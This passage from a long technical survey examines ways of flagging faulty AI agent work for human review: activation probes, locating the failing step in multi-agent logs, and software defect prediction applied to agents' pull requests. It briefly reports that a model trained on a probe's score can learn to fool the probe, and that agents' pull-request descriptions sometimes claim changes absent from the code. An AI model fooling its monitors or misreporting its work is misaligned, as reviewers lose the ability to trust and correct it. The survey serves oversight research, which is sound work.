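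A probe can still help if it reads the reasoning almost to the end. When Kirin accepted only the 70% of answers that the probe scored highest, 92.6% of them were correct, compared with 88.4% when the answers were ranked by simple features such as length and token probabilities. The early probe was less useful for choosing which answers to accept. It added nothing measurable to a predictor that used the agreement among four finished answers, so its main advantage is that it is available sooner.

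### Probes on agents

Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla (2026) report the most favorable results for agents. In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?*, they tested three small coding models on tasks in the Bash command line, SQL databases and Python, with up to ten turns per run. Their first method averages the activations at the end of each action and feeds the result to a logistic classifier. Their second measures how the activations change from one stage of the run to the next. They compared both methods with a predictor that uses 48 features of the token probabilities over the whole run.

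| Model | Tasks | Token probabilities | Changes in activations | Activations at actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | Bash | 0.743 | 0.761 | 0.814 |
| Qwen 14B | SQL | 0.743 | 0.771 | 0.842 |
| Qwen 14B | Python | 0.655 | 0.646 | 0.711 |
| Qwen 7B | Bash | 0.575 | 0.629 | 0.704 |
| Qwen 7B | SQL | 0.800 | 0.786 | 0.837 |
| Qwen 7B | Python | 0.684 | 0.659 | 0.718 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | Bash | 0.698 | 0.727 | 0.650 |
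| DeepSeek 6.7B | SQL | 0.726 | 0.624 | 0.788 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | Python | 0.645 | 0.670 | 0.784 |

In each of the nine settings, one of the two internal methods had the highest AUROC. The activations at actions scored highest in eight settings but below token probabilities in the ninth, so a team that had to choose one method in advance would do slightly worse than the combined result suggests.

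Mammen and colleagues' probes could have reached these scores by recognizing hard tasks rather than bad runs. Each model attempted each task only once, always choosing its most likely next token, so there are no successful and failed runs of the same task to compare. They also don't report how well the task description alone would predict failure. Task difficulty is a serious possible explanation because Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that early probes on agents were close to chance when comparing runs of the same task.

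The two findings are compatible because Mammen and colleagues' scores use activations from the whole run, which contain far more evidence than the first few turns. Repeating each task several times with some randomness would show whether that evidence includes signs of a bad run. A probe on the task prompt alone would also be a good baseline, since it uses no information from the run. Until someone runs those tests, the results support using a probe to decide which finished tasks to review, but not to choose between several attempts at one task or to stop a run early.

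### Marking doubtful names in a long text

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes it. A reviewer can use these scores to see which names, dates and citations are doubtful, whereas a single score for the whole answer doesn't show where to look.

To get training labels, the researchers had models write long, detailed answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each name, date or citation and marked it as supported or not. The probe learned to predict these labels from the activation at each token. A name or date gets the score of its highest-scoring token, because the error may be in only part of it, such as the final "02" in "born in 2002".

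On long answers by Llama-3.3-70B, the linear probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy. Training small additions to the model's weights along with the probe raised the probe's AUROC to 0.90. That version caught 72% of the unsupported items while wrongly flagging 10% of the supported ones. It also had an AUROC of 0.91 on medical answers, which weren't in its training data.

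Suppose a report contains 200 names, dates and citations, 20 of them invented. At those rates, the probe would flag about 14 of the invented items and 18 of the genuine ones. A reviewer who looked up all 32 flagged items would find those 14, while looking up 32 items at random would find about three. About six invented items would remain unflagged.

Obeso and colleagues consider their probes too unreliable for production use. When they used a probe to stop the model from answering doubtful questions, they could not reduce errors meaningfully without also losing about half of the correct answers. The probe is better suited to guiding a reviewer, because a false alarm then wastes only one lookup.

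The labels are imperfect too. A person who checked 50 of them agreed with 84%. In a test with errors planted in Wikipedia text, the labeling process found 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged items. Some of the probe's apparent mistakes may therefore be errors in the labels, and the probe may also be wrong in some cases where it agrees with them.

These probes can also miss false statements that link real things, such as a claim that a real scientist worked at a real university when they never did. Marking individual names and citations in an agent's research reports could still save reviewers a lot of reading. Its value for code is unknown because Obeso and colleagues didn't test code. An invented function name resembles an invented citation, but running the program will often reveal the mistake anyway.

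### Access, retraining and drift

Reading activations requires access to the model's weights or cooperation from the company that runs it, which rules out most commercial models. A partial solution is to run the finished text through an open model that has a probe. Obeso and colleagues found that probes' AUROCs were typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower on text by other models than on text by the model they were built for. But they tested only five open models, and every probe did worse on text by larger models than on text by smaller ones. The largest had 70 billion parameters, so a probe on a small open model may do poorly on text by today's best commercial models.

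Even with an open model, the serving software may need changes. Fast serving systems discard activations as soon as they have produced a token, so Mammen and colleagues had to run each recorded trajectory through the model again to recover the activations. They estimate that a probe built into the serving system would take less than 0.05 milliseconds per action.

Each new model generally needs its own probe, because the numbers in its activations have different meanings. Training one is quick once a team has labeled outcomes. In Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia tests, probes trained on 160 examples gave usable results, and probes trained on 2,560 did as well as those trained on the full set of more than 48,000. Closely related models may be able to share a probe. Kirin's probes for ranking candidate answers worked almost unchanged on two other versions of the same model. However,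 in a small test of a different task, they did no better than chance at predicting which of the model's own answers were correct.

A probe can also become less accurate when the work or the settings change, even if the model stays the same. Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones. A team should retest its probe on recently checked work after any change to the model, the prompts, the reasoning effort or the mix of tasks. It should also avoid using the probe's score as a training reward because, as Kirin warns, the model can learn to fool the probe.

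## Finding the step where a run went wrong

A failure score for a whole run helps a reviewer choose which run to open, but not where to look in it. *Failure attribution* means finding the step and component that caused a failure. The best current methods find the exact step in about half of failed runs on the main benchmark, but most of those runs have ten steps or fewer. The methods do much worse on long runs, where reviewers most need help.

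### The earliest decisive error

Most research on failure attribution uses multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share a task. For example, one agent browses the web while another does calculations. In these systems, the component responsible for a failure is one of the agents.

A failed run can contain several mistakes, so researchers need a rule for choosing one. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines a *decisive error* as a mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success, assuming the later steps had adjusted to the correction. If several mistakes qualify, the earliest is the decisive error.

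*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the agents had to count the films that appeared in both of two top-ten lists. At step 12, one agent retrieved a table with the right information. At step 16, another agent made the decisive error by overlooking *Demon Slayer*, which was tenth in the table, and counting the eleventh film instead. The failure became visible at step 19, which gave the answer as five films instead of six.

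Failure attribution is easier than forecasting because the method starts with a finished run that is known to have failed. Some tests also supply the correct answer. A method that warns early that a whole run will fail has none of this information.

### How people label the faulty step

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs on questions that mostly require web research or reading files. In 126 of the runs, an algorithm had assembled a team of agents for the question, and these runs have at most ten steps. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and average 52 steps, with a maximum of 130.

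Three experts labeled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. This took 84 hours in total, or almost half an hour per run. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels, and they settled those cases by discussing them.

The experts disagree partly because several agents often make mistakes in the same run, so the experts have to judge which mistake was serious enough to cause the failure. They can't observe what would have happened if an agent had acted differently. They may also have to visit the websites an agent used, to find out whether it overlooked a fact or the fact wasn't there.

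*Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to estimate someone's earnings from collecting bottles, using prices from Wikipedia. A "recycling expert" agent repeatedly failed to find the prices, and then a "validation expert" agent used an assumed price. The decisive error is the assumed price, but a reasonable person could easily blame the failed search instead. A method that picks the search would score zero on this run, even though it would lead a reviewer close to the right step.

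### Three ways to search a log

Zhang and colleagues tested three procedures using GPT-4o, now an old model. In the first, the model reads the whole log at once and identifies the agent that made the mistake and the step where it happened. In the second, it reads one step at a time and stops when it identifies a mistake. In the third, a binary search, it picks the half of the log where the mistake seems to be, then repeats this on the chosen half until one step is left. The table shows how often each procedure was right when the model wasn't given the correct answer to the question.

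| Procedure | Agent, short runs | Step, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log at once | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| Step by step | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Binary search | 30% | 17% | 36% | 7% |

Reading the whole log was best for finding the responsible agent, probably because the model could compare all the agents' behavior. Reading step by step was better for finding the exact step in long runs, but it used about five times as many tokens. Zhang and colleagues also combined the two, using the whole log to choose an agent and then searching only that agent's steps. This found the exact step in 12% of the long runs, but used almost nine times as many tokens as reading the whole log once.

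None of these procedures is accurate enough to save a reviewer much work. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, found that simply choosing the longest step correctly identified where the run went wrong in 20% of the long runs they tested.

Newer models alone haven't solved the problem. Deng and colleagues repeated the whole-log procedure with three recent models, and it found the exact step in only 15% to 18% of all 184 runs. Binary search improved more, to between 32% and 38%.

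### Tracing a symptom back to its cause

The original mistake is hard to find mainly because later steps often look worse. For example, an agent may run a plausible search with the wrong date, then take ten obviously confused steps. Xia and colleagues found that methods often attribute failures to agents that check or retrieve information late in a run, because earlier mistakes first become visible there. In their method, AgentLocate, three evaluators review a judge model's first guess, and the judge is then trained on their comments. It found the exact step in 38% of short runs with a small open model.

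Deng and colleagues' method, DeFA, works out which steps used information from which earlier steps. A language model uses these links to list suspicious steps and trace where each error came from and what it affected. It then chooses the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed. With GLM-5.2 as the model, DeFA found the exact step in 52.7% of the Who&When runs, compared with 43.5% for the best of seven other methods. When the model made its final choice from the same candidate steps without the links between errors, accuracy fell to 40.2%.

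DeFA was right only 17.2% of the time on runs of 33 to 130 steps. That figure is rough because only about 29 runs are that long, but the drop is still large enough to matter.

*FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) adds a description of how the task should have gone. A model writes this description from the task, the agents' roles and tools, and the wrong final answer, without seeing the steps in between. The description helps because an agent's steps can all be consistent with one another and still rest on the same early mistake. The best versions of FALAT found the exact step in 46.0% of the short runs and 29.1% of the long ones.

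Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method, SOAP, trains on failed runs without any labels for the faulty step, though it uses a few labeled runs to tune its settings. A small open model reads the run, and SOAP gives each step a first score based on the model's activations. It then raises the scores of steps that later suspicious steps rely on:

final score = own score + *γ* × average score of the later steps that rely on it

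The average gives more weight to later steps that rely heavily on the step being scored. SOAP measures this reliance by how much the model attends to the scored step while reading the later one. The number *γ* sets the size of the correction. Suppose a faulty piece of code scores 2 and the error message that follows, which is the last step, scores 3. If *γ* is 0.6, the code's final score is 2 + 0.6 × 3 = 3.8, while the message's score stays at 3.

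SOAP found the exact step in 47.6% of short runs and 34.5% of long ones, and took less than a second per run. The correction raised accuracy by more than eight percentage points on short runs but only about one point on long runs, which is within the noise. DeFA is probably more accurate overall, but its results imply an accuracy of roughly 30% on the long runs, so neither method is clearly ahead there.

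### Planted errors are easier to find

Researchers get much higher figures in tests where they insert an error into a run themselves. The resulting labels are reliable and easy to produce, but the inserted errors may differ from the ones agents make on their own.

The clearest example is RecordRoute (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026), a simple classifier that uses the words and short strings of characters in each step. It learns by comparing the faulty step with the other steps in the same run. It found the exact step 90.9% of the time on 6,257 runs with planted errors. But on natural failures, it was right 37.5% of the time on Who&When's short runs and 27.1% on TraceElephant, a benchmark of 218 longer runs.

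Some of that gap comes from length, because the runs with planted errors average only six steps. But RecordRoute may also have learned to recognize signs that an error was planted. It still found 86.8% of the planted errors after Duan and colleagues hid the task and masked the content words in each step, which should have removed most of the evidence about what the agent got wrong. RecordRoute also adapted poorly to agent programs that weren't in its training data. On runs from those programs, it was right 49.0% of the time, while always choosing the last step was right 49.4% of the time.

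Methods that weren't trained on planted errors show the same pattern. When GLM-5.2 read the whole log at once, it found 69.7% of planted errors in Deng and colleagues' tests, but only 17.9% of the natural ones in Who&When. A team comparing products should therefore ask whether the advertised accuracy was measured on natural failures.

### How many steps a reviewer must read

A method can help a reviewer without finding the exact step if it narrows the search enough. Rafi and colleagues report how often the faulty step is within a certain distance of FALAT's prediction. For a distance of one step, a reviewer reads the predicted step and any step directly before or after it, so up to three steps. SOAP ranks every step, so a reviewer can read the three or five with the highest scores. The table shows how often the steps each approach selects include the faulty one in the long runs. The ranges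 cover the language models each group tested.

| Steps read | Around FALAT's prediction | Ranked highest by SOAP |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22–29% | 29–34% |
| 3 | 22–33% | 43% |
| 5 | 26–37% | 51–60% |
| 7 | 33–40% | – |
| 11 | 43–53% | – |

Five random steps from a 52-step run would include the faulty one about 10% of the time, so both methods do better than chance. Reading from the beginning is a better baseline than random selection. In the long runs, the decisive error comes about 16 steps in on average, so a reviewer who recognizes it on sight would read about that many. If the reviewer reads SOAP's top five steps first, finds the error half the time and otherwise starts from the beginning, the average falls to about 13. The real saving may be smaller, since the five steps can be hard to judge without the steps around them.

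On short runs, the methods save a reviewer even less reading, although their scores look better. SOAP's top three steps include the faulty one about 75% of the time, and RecordRoute's include it 78% of the time. The first three steps of the run already include it 52% of the time, and a reviewer who reads in order reaches it after about four steps.

A tolerance window can also make a sophisticated method look unnecessary. When guesses within three steps of the faulty step counted as correct, DeFA found 71.7% of the faulty steps in Who&When, while the same model reading the whole log at once found 68.5%. That window spans up to seven steps, which is most of a ten-step run, so the comparison is weak evidence about long runs.

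### Flagging subtasks without knowing the outcome

All of these methods start from a failed run. *VeriLA* (Sung, Kim and Zhang, 2025) instead trains a verifier to judge each part of a run without information about whether the run succeeded.

VeriLA works with a system that divides a task into subtasks and gives each one to a specialized agent. People first write down what each agent should do, what its output should look like and how to judge that output. For example, an agent that subtracts must start with the right numbers, get the right result and return it in the right format. A language model scores each output against these criteria. A verifier then combines the scores with measures of the agent's uncertainty and the subtask's place in the plan, and predicts whether a person would mark the output as a failure.

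In one test problem, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. In one failed run, the first agent calculated that five eggs were left after breakfast instead of 13, and the next two agents produced nothing useful. A reviewer who sees all three subtasks flagged can follow the plan back to the first subtask.

The verifier's average accuracy was 88% on four sets of mathematics problems. This figure is hard to interpret because Sung and colleagues don't report the accuracy of simply passing every subtask, which could be high if failures are rare. They also removed tasks with invalid plans before the test, so the result doesn't cover planning mistakes.

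The labels are another problem. On the largest set, three people judged each of 1,975 subtasks, and the researchers kept only the 973 on which all three agreed, so the verifier was trained on the clearer half of the cases. These subtasks were only steps in school-level arithmetic, and people would probably disagree more about whether a step in a large coding task met expectations.

VeriLA also combines its subtask scores to rank whole tasks, so reviewers with limited time can start with the most suspicious ones. Sung and colleagues haven't tested whether this ranking helps actual reviewers.

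### Using step location in targeted checks

Locating the faulty step is most useful after a test, a user or a reviewer has found a failure. It can then suggest where to start reading, although that step isn't always the best place to intervene.

It can also reveal patterns across many failed runs. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on the long runs, all three procedures identified which agent made decisive errors most often, even though they were wrong about most individual steps. A team could use such a count to decide which agent's work to check more often. The team should first confirm the count by hand on a sample of runs, because the procedures tend to attribute errors to agents that work late in a run.

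Even imperfect diagnoses can help prevent later failures. Deng and colleagues fed DeFA's output into a system that turns lessons from past runs into written instructions for an agent. On 100 new spreadsheet tasks, the agents' success rates were 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the system's usual diagnoses.

Rafi and colleagues point out that several small errors can combine to cause a failure with no single faulty step, and their method isn't designed to handle these cases. There is also little evidence on trajectories of several hundred steps, which coding agents can produce, since the longest run in Who&When has 130.

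The most serious limitation of methods such as DeFA and SOAP is that they can't identify runs that look successful but are wrong, because they always name a step, even if the run contains no error. In the example of 1,000 code changes, the failure score selects 200 for review, of which 60 are faulty. A step locator would point to a suspicious step in all 200, including the 140 sound ones.

Suppose the reviewers of those 200 changes read only the five most suspicious steps of each run, and those steps include the fault in half of the faulty runs. Even if the reviewers recognize every fault they read, a change in which they find nothing wrong has an 18% chance of being faulty, down from 30% before they looked. That is higher than the 10% fault rate across all 1,000 changes, so the reviewers can't accept a change just because they found nothing wrong in those five steps.

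## What software defect prediction teaches

Long before agents wrote code, software engineers were estimating which parts of a program were most likely to contain faults, so that testers and reviewers could start there. This is called *software defect prediction*. Researchers in this field can compare their predictions with years of faults that people found in real products, which few studies of agents can do. Simple formulas have often picked out a fifth of a program's files that contained most of its known faults. But the benefit is much smaller when measured by faults found per line read, and at Google the predictions had no visible effect on what developers did.

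### The usual features

Most predictors use facts that a program can extract from a project's version history. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, Kamei, Shihab and colleagues (2013) use 14 features in five groups to score each change as a developer submits it.

| Group | Examples | Reason to expect a link with faults |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Lines added, lines deleted | More new code leaves more room for mistakes |
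| Diffusion | Number of files and subsystems changed | The author has to keep track of more places |
| History | Number of developers who changed the files before | Files that many people have changed contain more faults |
| Purpose | Whether the change fixes a fault | Files that had faults before tend to have more |
| Experience | The author's past changes | Developers who commit regularly introduce fewer faults |

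One diffusion feature measures how evenly a change is spread over its files. It uses the same formula as semantic entropy, with *p* as each file's share of the changed lines, and divides the result by the highest possible value. A change of 30, 20 and 10 lines in three files scores 0.92, while a change of 58, 1 and 1 lines scores 0.15.

A file's history is often more informative than its contents. *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (1998) found that, in a very large and long-lived system, records of past changes generally predicted faults better than measurements of the code. In the open-source projects that Kamei and colleagues studied, a change was riskier if it touched many files or fixed an earlier fault, and less risky if nobody had changed the files for a long time. Fixes are risky partly because they often fail. Kamei and colleagues cite a study of four operating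 systems by Yin and colleagues, in which 15% to 24% of fixes were wrong. They also cite Eyolfson and colleagues, who found more bugs in changes made between midnight and 4 a.m. than in those made between 7 a.m. and noon.

### A fifth of the files, most of the faults

In *Predicting the location and number of faults in large software systems*, Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell (2005) predicted how many faults each file would have in a program's next release. They used negative binomial regression, which suits counts that are zero for most files and high for a few. They based each prediction on the file's current code and its history of changes and faults.

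They tested the regression on two large industrial systems, one with 17 quarterly releases and the other with nine releases over two years. In every release, the 20% of files with the highest predictions contained between 71% and 92% of the faults that people found, averaging 83%. A much simpler version still reached 73% on one system and 74% on the other. In *Identifying fault-prone files in large industrial software systems*, Weyuker and Ostrand look back on 170 releases of nine systems. The flagged files contained most of the bugs every time.

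These results depend on how unevenly the faults are distributed. In *Using Static Analysis to Determine Where to Focus Dynamic Testing Effort*, Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell followed an inventory system through twelve releases. By the twelfth, only 120 of its 1,740 files (7%) had any known fault, so a perfect predictor would have needed to flag only those files. If the faults in an agent's work are less concentrated, the same method will find a smaller share of them.

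### Long files take longer to read

For each release of the inventory system, Ostrand and colleagues sorted the files by length into five groups with roughly equal numbers of lines. In the first release, the group with the shortest files had 398, averaging 73 lines each, and the group with the longest had 12, averaging about 2,400. Reading the 12 longest files would therefore take about as long as reading the 398 shortest.

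Longer files had more faults each, but not many more per line. Across all the releases, the longest files had about 20% more faults per thousand lines than the shortest.

A defect predictor can easily look impressive without saving reviewers any work. In the first release, the longest 16% of files (92 files) contained about 60% of the code. If faults were spread evenly across lines of code, those files would also contain about 60% of the faults, so a predictor could find them by ranking files on length alone. But a reviewer would still have to read about 60% of the code to find those faults.

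*Effort-aware evaluation* avoids this problem by setting the review budget in lines or hours instead of files or changes. Ostrand and colleagues took a step toward this in their 2005 paper, where they also ranked one system's files by predicted faults per thousand lines. The top 20% of files in this ranking contained 62% of the faults, but much less code than the top 20% in the original ranking.

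One effort-aware score for a code change is its chance of being faulty divided by its number of lines. Suppose one change has 1,000 lines and a 50% chance of being faulty, while 20 others each have 50 lines and a 10% chance. Reading the long change uncovers half a fault on average. Reading the 20 short ones covers the same number of lines and uncovers two, even though each is less likely to be faulty.

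Kamei and colleagues applied an effort-aware measure to more than 250,000 changes in six open-source and five commercial projects. Reviewers who followed the predictions and read 20% of the changed lines would reach about 35% of the changes that caused faults. For the team with 1,000 changes, whose reviewers catch 70% of the faults they read, reviewers would catch about 25 faults, compared with 14 if they read at random.

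The choice of measure can reverse a feature's effect. In the commercial projects Kamei and colleagues studied, spreading a change over more of the code raised its predicted risk in the ordinary model but lowered it in the effort-aware one. This is probably because widely spread changes are also long, so they are more likely to contain a fault but have fewer faults per line.

Lines of code are only a rough measure of effort. A reviewer who opens 20 short changes has to understand the purpose of each one, and a line count leaves out that time. Kamei and colleagues also treat every fault as equally serious. To correct for both problems, a team can add a fixed number of minutes per change to the effort estimate and multiply the chance of a fault by the harm it would do.

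### Tracing a fault back to its cause

To train a predictor of faulty changes, researchers need to know which past changes were faulty. Most use the SZZ algorithm, named after its inventors, Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller. It looks for changes that fixed a bug, usually by searching their descriptions for words such as "fix" or "bug". It then finds the earlier change that last touched the lines the fix altered or removed, and labels that change as *bug-inducing*.

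For example, a developer writes a rule in March that admits customers whose age is greater than 18. In June, a colleague changes "greater than" to "at least", with the description "fix age check". SZZ correctly blames the March change. But if somebody had reformatted that line in April, a basic version of SZZ would blame the reformatting. And if the fix had only added a missing check, SZZ would have no altered line to trace.

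Such mistakes are common. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) uses a popular implementation of SZZ and cites an earlier test of it. In that test, only 39% of the changes it flagged had caused a bug, and it found 67% of the changes that did cause one.

Bug reports are unreliable too. *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature* (2013) describes a manual check of more than 7,000 reports from five open-source projects. A third of the reports filed as bugs were about something else, such as a new feature or a documentation change. As a result, an average of 39% of the files marked as defective had never had a bug. A predictor trained on these labels partly learns which files people keep improving.

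Labels also arrive late. In Patel and colleagues' collection of real defects, the median time from the faulty change to its fix was 88 days, so a team's newest changes will look safer than they are. The team should leave the last few months of changes out of the training data. It can also get better labels than SZZ provides by asking whoever fixes a fault to record which change caused it.

### Old faults and new ones

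A file that was faulty in one release is often still faulty in the next. In *From Illusion to Insight*, Hesamolhokama, Rohani and colleagues (2025) show how this can inflate a predictor's results. They built a naive predictor that gives each file the label it had in the previous version and assumes every new file is sound. They compared it with trained models, including a random forest that uses the code as input. The table shows the results on six open-source projects.

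| Project | F1, old label | F1, random forest | AUROC, old label | AUROC, random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucene | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| Groovy | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Derby | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Camel | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| HBase | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| JRuby | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Hesamolhokama and colleagues conclude that trained models offer almost nothing beyond the old labels. That is true of F1, but the random forest has a higher AUROC on every project, partly because the old label gives only two possible scores and so leaves many ties. A team that needs a ranked list would still be better off with the random forest.

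Both methods are poor at finding new faults. Only 0.5% to 3.5% of files went from sound to faulty between versions, so a predictor can miss nearly all of them and still score well. The researchers also gave language models the changes to each file and its previous label. The six models they report in detail correctly classified 97% to 99% of the files that stayed sound, but found at most 4% of the newly faulty ones.

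A system in which four language models debated each change found 41% of the newly faulty files but also wrongly flagged 23% of those that stayed sound. Of every 1,000 files in Lucene, about 643 changed and stayed sound, and 19 became faulty. At those rates, the system would flag about 156 of these files, and eight of those would be newly faulty. That is one in 20, compared with one in 35 for files picked at random. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

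A predictor based on old labels resembles a monitor that recognizes hard tasks instead of bad runs. It will send reviewers to the same fragile part of the program every week, which is reasonable if most faults occur there. But it can't identify which of this week's changes to that part introduced a new fault. A team should therefore test its predictor separately on files with no known faults.

Predictors often don't transfer well to other projects either. Kamei and colleagues report that Zimmermann and colleagues (2009) tried to use one project's data to predict faults in another, across seven commercial and four open-source projects, and found that no single factor made such predictions accurate. Kamei, McIntosh and Hassan (2015) found that models for scoring changes worked best on a new project when the researchers chose the training data carefully. A team without its own history should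 therefore look for similar projects rather than gather as much data as possible.

### Why an accurate warning may change nothing

Lewis, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?*, deployed a bug predictor across Google and found no identifiable change in developers' behavior. Poor predictions may not have been the main reason. Boyter (2015) quotes one of the paper's authors, who says the algorithm Google's predictor was based on had done well at finding bad code when developers reviewed its results. The same author thinks automated uses are more promising, such as running the tests most likely to fail first.

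One plausible explanation is that a warning about risky code gives a developer nothing specific to do. Kamei and colleagues make a similar complaint about predictions for whole files. Somebody still has to find the fault within the file, and it may be unclear who should look, since some Mozilla files have had up to 155 developers. The warning may also come a year after the change that caused the problem. Kamei and colleagues therefore prefer to score each change as soon as it is made, while its author still remembers the reasons for it. Yan, Xia and colleagues (2020) applied this approach at the Chinese technology company Alibaba in *Effort-Aware Just-in-Time Defect Identification in Practice*.

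A team can build the prediction into the approval process for agents' work, so that a high score automatically blocks a change until a person approves it. Nobody then has to notice a warning and decide to act on it. Anthropic's risk tiers work roughly this way, because they determine which changes an agent may approve. A reviewer could still approve a blocked change without reading it properly, so the team should measure how many faults its reviewers find in such changes.

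### Predicting which agent changes need the most review

Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, used features like these to predict which pull requests by coding agents would need the most review. They studied 33,707 pull requests in 2,807 public repositories and aimed to identify the top 20% by total reviews and comments. The predictor used only what was available when the agent submitted its work, including the lines and files changed, the file types, the length of the description and which agent wrote the code.

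When Dao and colleagues trained the predictor on the earlier pull requests and tested it on the later ones, its AUROC was 0.96. A team that reviewed the 20% of pull requests it ranked highest would cover 69% of the high-effort ones. But the number of changed lines alone had an AUROC of 0.93, so the other features added little. They mattered more in repositories not in the training data, where the AUROC was 0.83 for the full predictor and 0.65 for size alone.

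The features also helped distinguish pull requests of similar size. Among those with 124 to 324 changed lines, half of the predictor's top-ranked 20% needed a lot of review, compared with a third when they were ranked by size alone. Among those with fewer than 51 changed lines, only 3.5% of even the top-ranked 20% needed a lot of review.

Dao and colleagues suggest using the predictor to quickly turn away low-quality contributions that take a lot of review effort. Their data are better evidence of effort than of low quality, because they measured how much discussion a pull request received, not whether its code was faulty. A sound change can attract dozens of comments if it is controversial, and reviewers don't comment on faults they miss. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which reviewers with AI assistance raised more minor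 issues but found no more serious defects. The number of comments can therefore rise without any increase in serious faults.

The most worrying cases are the 28% of pull requests that people or automated rules merged within a minute, since hardly anyone can have read them that quickly. They count as low-effort however many faults they contain, so a predictor trained on this target learns to rate similar changes as safe. A team can use this predictor to plan its reviewers' time, but needs a separate one, trained on faults, to decide which changes can go unread.

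The predictor also missed some of the cases it was meant to find, typically small pull requests that looked safe but stalled because the agent couldn't deal with a reviewer's subjective feedback.

### Whether agents' changes cause more bugs

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues studied faults by comparing 2,275 merged pull requests by agents with 2,275 by people, all from Python projects. They divided each project's period of agent use into four equal parts and took the same number of agents' and people's pull requests from each. The SZZ algorithm linked a smaller share of the agents' pull requests to later bugs in all four parts, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last part, where it was still very small.

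The errors in SZZ could hide a large difference. Suppose 20% of people's changes and 10% of agents' changes actually caused bugs. If SZZ were as unreliable as in the test that Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite, and wrongly flagged sound changes by both groups at the same rate, it would flag about 28% of people's changes and 23% of agents', making a twofold difference look small. If agents instead caused bugs twice as often as people, the difference would also look small, though probably in the other direction.

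The comparison also covers only changes that reviewers accepted. In these projects, reviewers merged about 85% of people's pull requests and 77% of agents', so they may have rejected more faulty work from agents than from people. The researchers matched the two groups by time but not by task, and agents mostly did repetitive, well-structured work, which is easier to get right.

The result gives a team little reason to treat a change as risky just because an agent wrote it, though it doesn't show that agents write safer code than people. The agents' merged pull requests also received more comments on average (2.2 compared with 1.5) without a higher rate of bugs, which supports the distinction between discussion and faults.

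### Features that lose their meaning

Features that describe the code should still help predict defects when an agent wrote it. A long change to a file with many past faults is likely to be risky whoever wrote it. But a predictor trained on people's work may need new weights, since a file that an agent edits ten times in a day may be more stable than one that ten developers had to correct.

Developer experience is harder to carry over to agents. A developer who has made 500 changes to a project has usually learned from them, but an agent may start each run with no memory of its earlier work, so an account with thousands of changes could greatly overstate its experience. If one agent writes everything, nearly every change also gets the same experience value, which can't help rank them. The agent's success rate on similar tasks is a better measure, and the team should start a new record when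 the underlying model changes.

Counting the developers who have worked on a file can be misleading in a similar way. A file edited by 20 runs of one agent appears to have a single author, even though each run may have had no record of why the others made their changes. The time of day is also unlikely to matter in the way it did for people, because agents don't get tired, but it could still matter if people supervise agents less closely at night.

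Predictors often use the description of a change to decide whether it is a fix, so descriptions need particular care. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, compared descriptions with code in 23,247 pull requests by agents. Their method flagged a clear mismatch in 1.7% of them, ranging from 0.4% for the agent Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. In a test against human judgments, the method found only 55% of the mismatches, so the true share may be higher. Among 432 descriptions the researchers classified as at least partly wrong, the most common problem was describing changes that weren't in the code.

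Most descriptions are accurate, but they may not help much to predict trouble. In Dao and colleagues' tests on new repositories, a language model that read the descriptions had an AUROC of only 0.52 for predicting review effort. Dao and colleagues also found that agents whose descriptions included a plan were less likely to abandon a pull request after feedback. They detected plans by searching for phrases such as "plan:" or "steps:", and they advise rejecting complex changes that lack a plan. If a team adopted that rule, its developers could tell their agents to include a plan every time, and the presence of a plan would no longer distinguish good work from bad.

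A mismatch between a pull request's description and its code may be a more useful feature than the description itself. Reviewers accepted 28% of the pull requests that Gong and colleagues flagged for such a mismatch, compared with 80% of the others. The link remained after the researchers accounted for size, number of files, type of task and agent. A description that claims nonexistent changes is a good reason to look more closely, although rejection isn't proof of a fault. A program can check for some mismatches before a reviewer opens the pull request.

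Kamei and colleagues wanted to score changes immediately so that developers would get a warning while they still remembered why they had made a change. When an agent makes the change, its run is over by the time the warning arrives, and the person who requested the change may never have read the code. The trajectory is the best remaining record of the reasons, so a team should store it with the change and show it to whoever investigates the warning.

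## Turning a score into a rule for what to check

A failure score ranks work by how likely it is to be wrong, but a team still has to decide how far down the ranking to check. Research on selective prediction offers three ways to set the cut-off: by the effort a check takes, by the highest error rate the team will accept in unchecked work, or by the number of checks it can do.

### Chow's rule and the selection function

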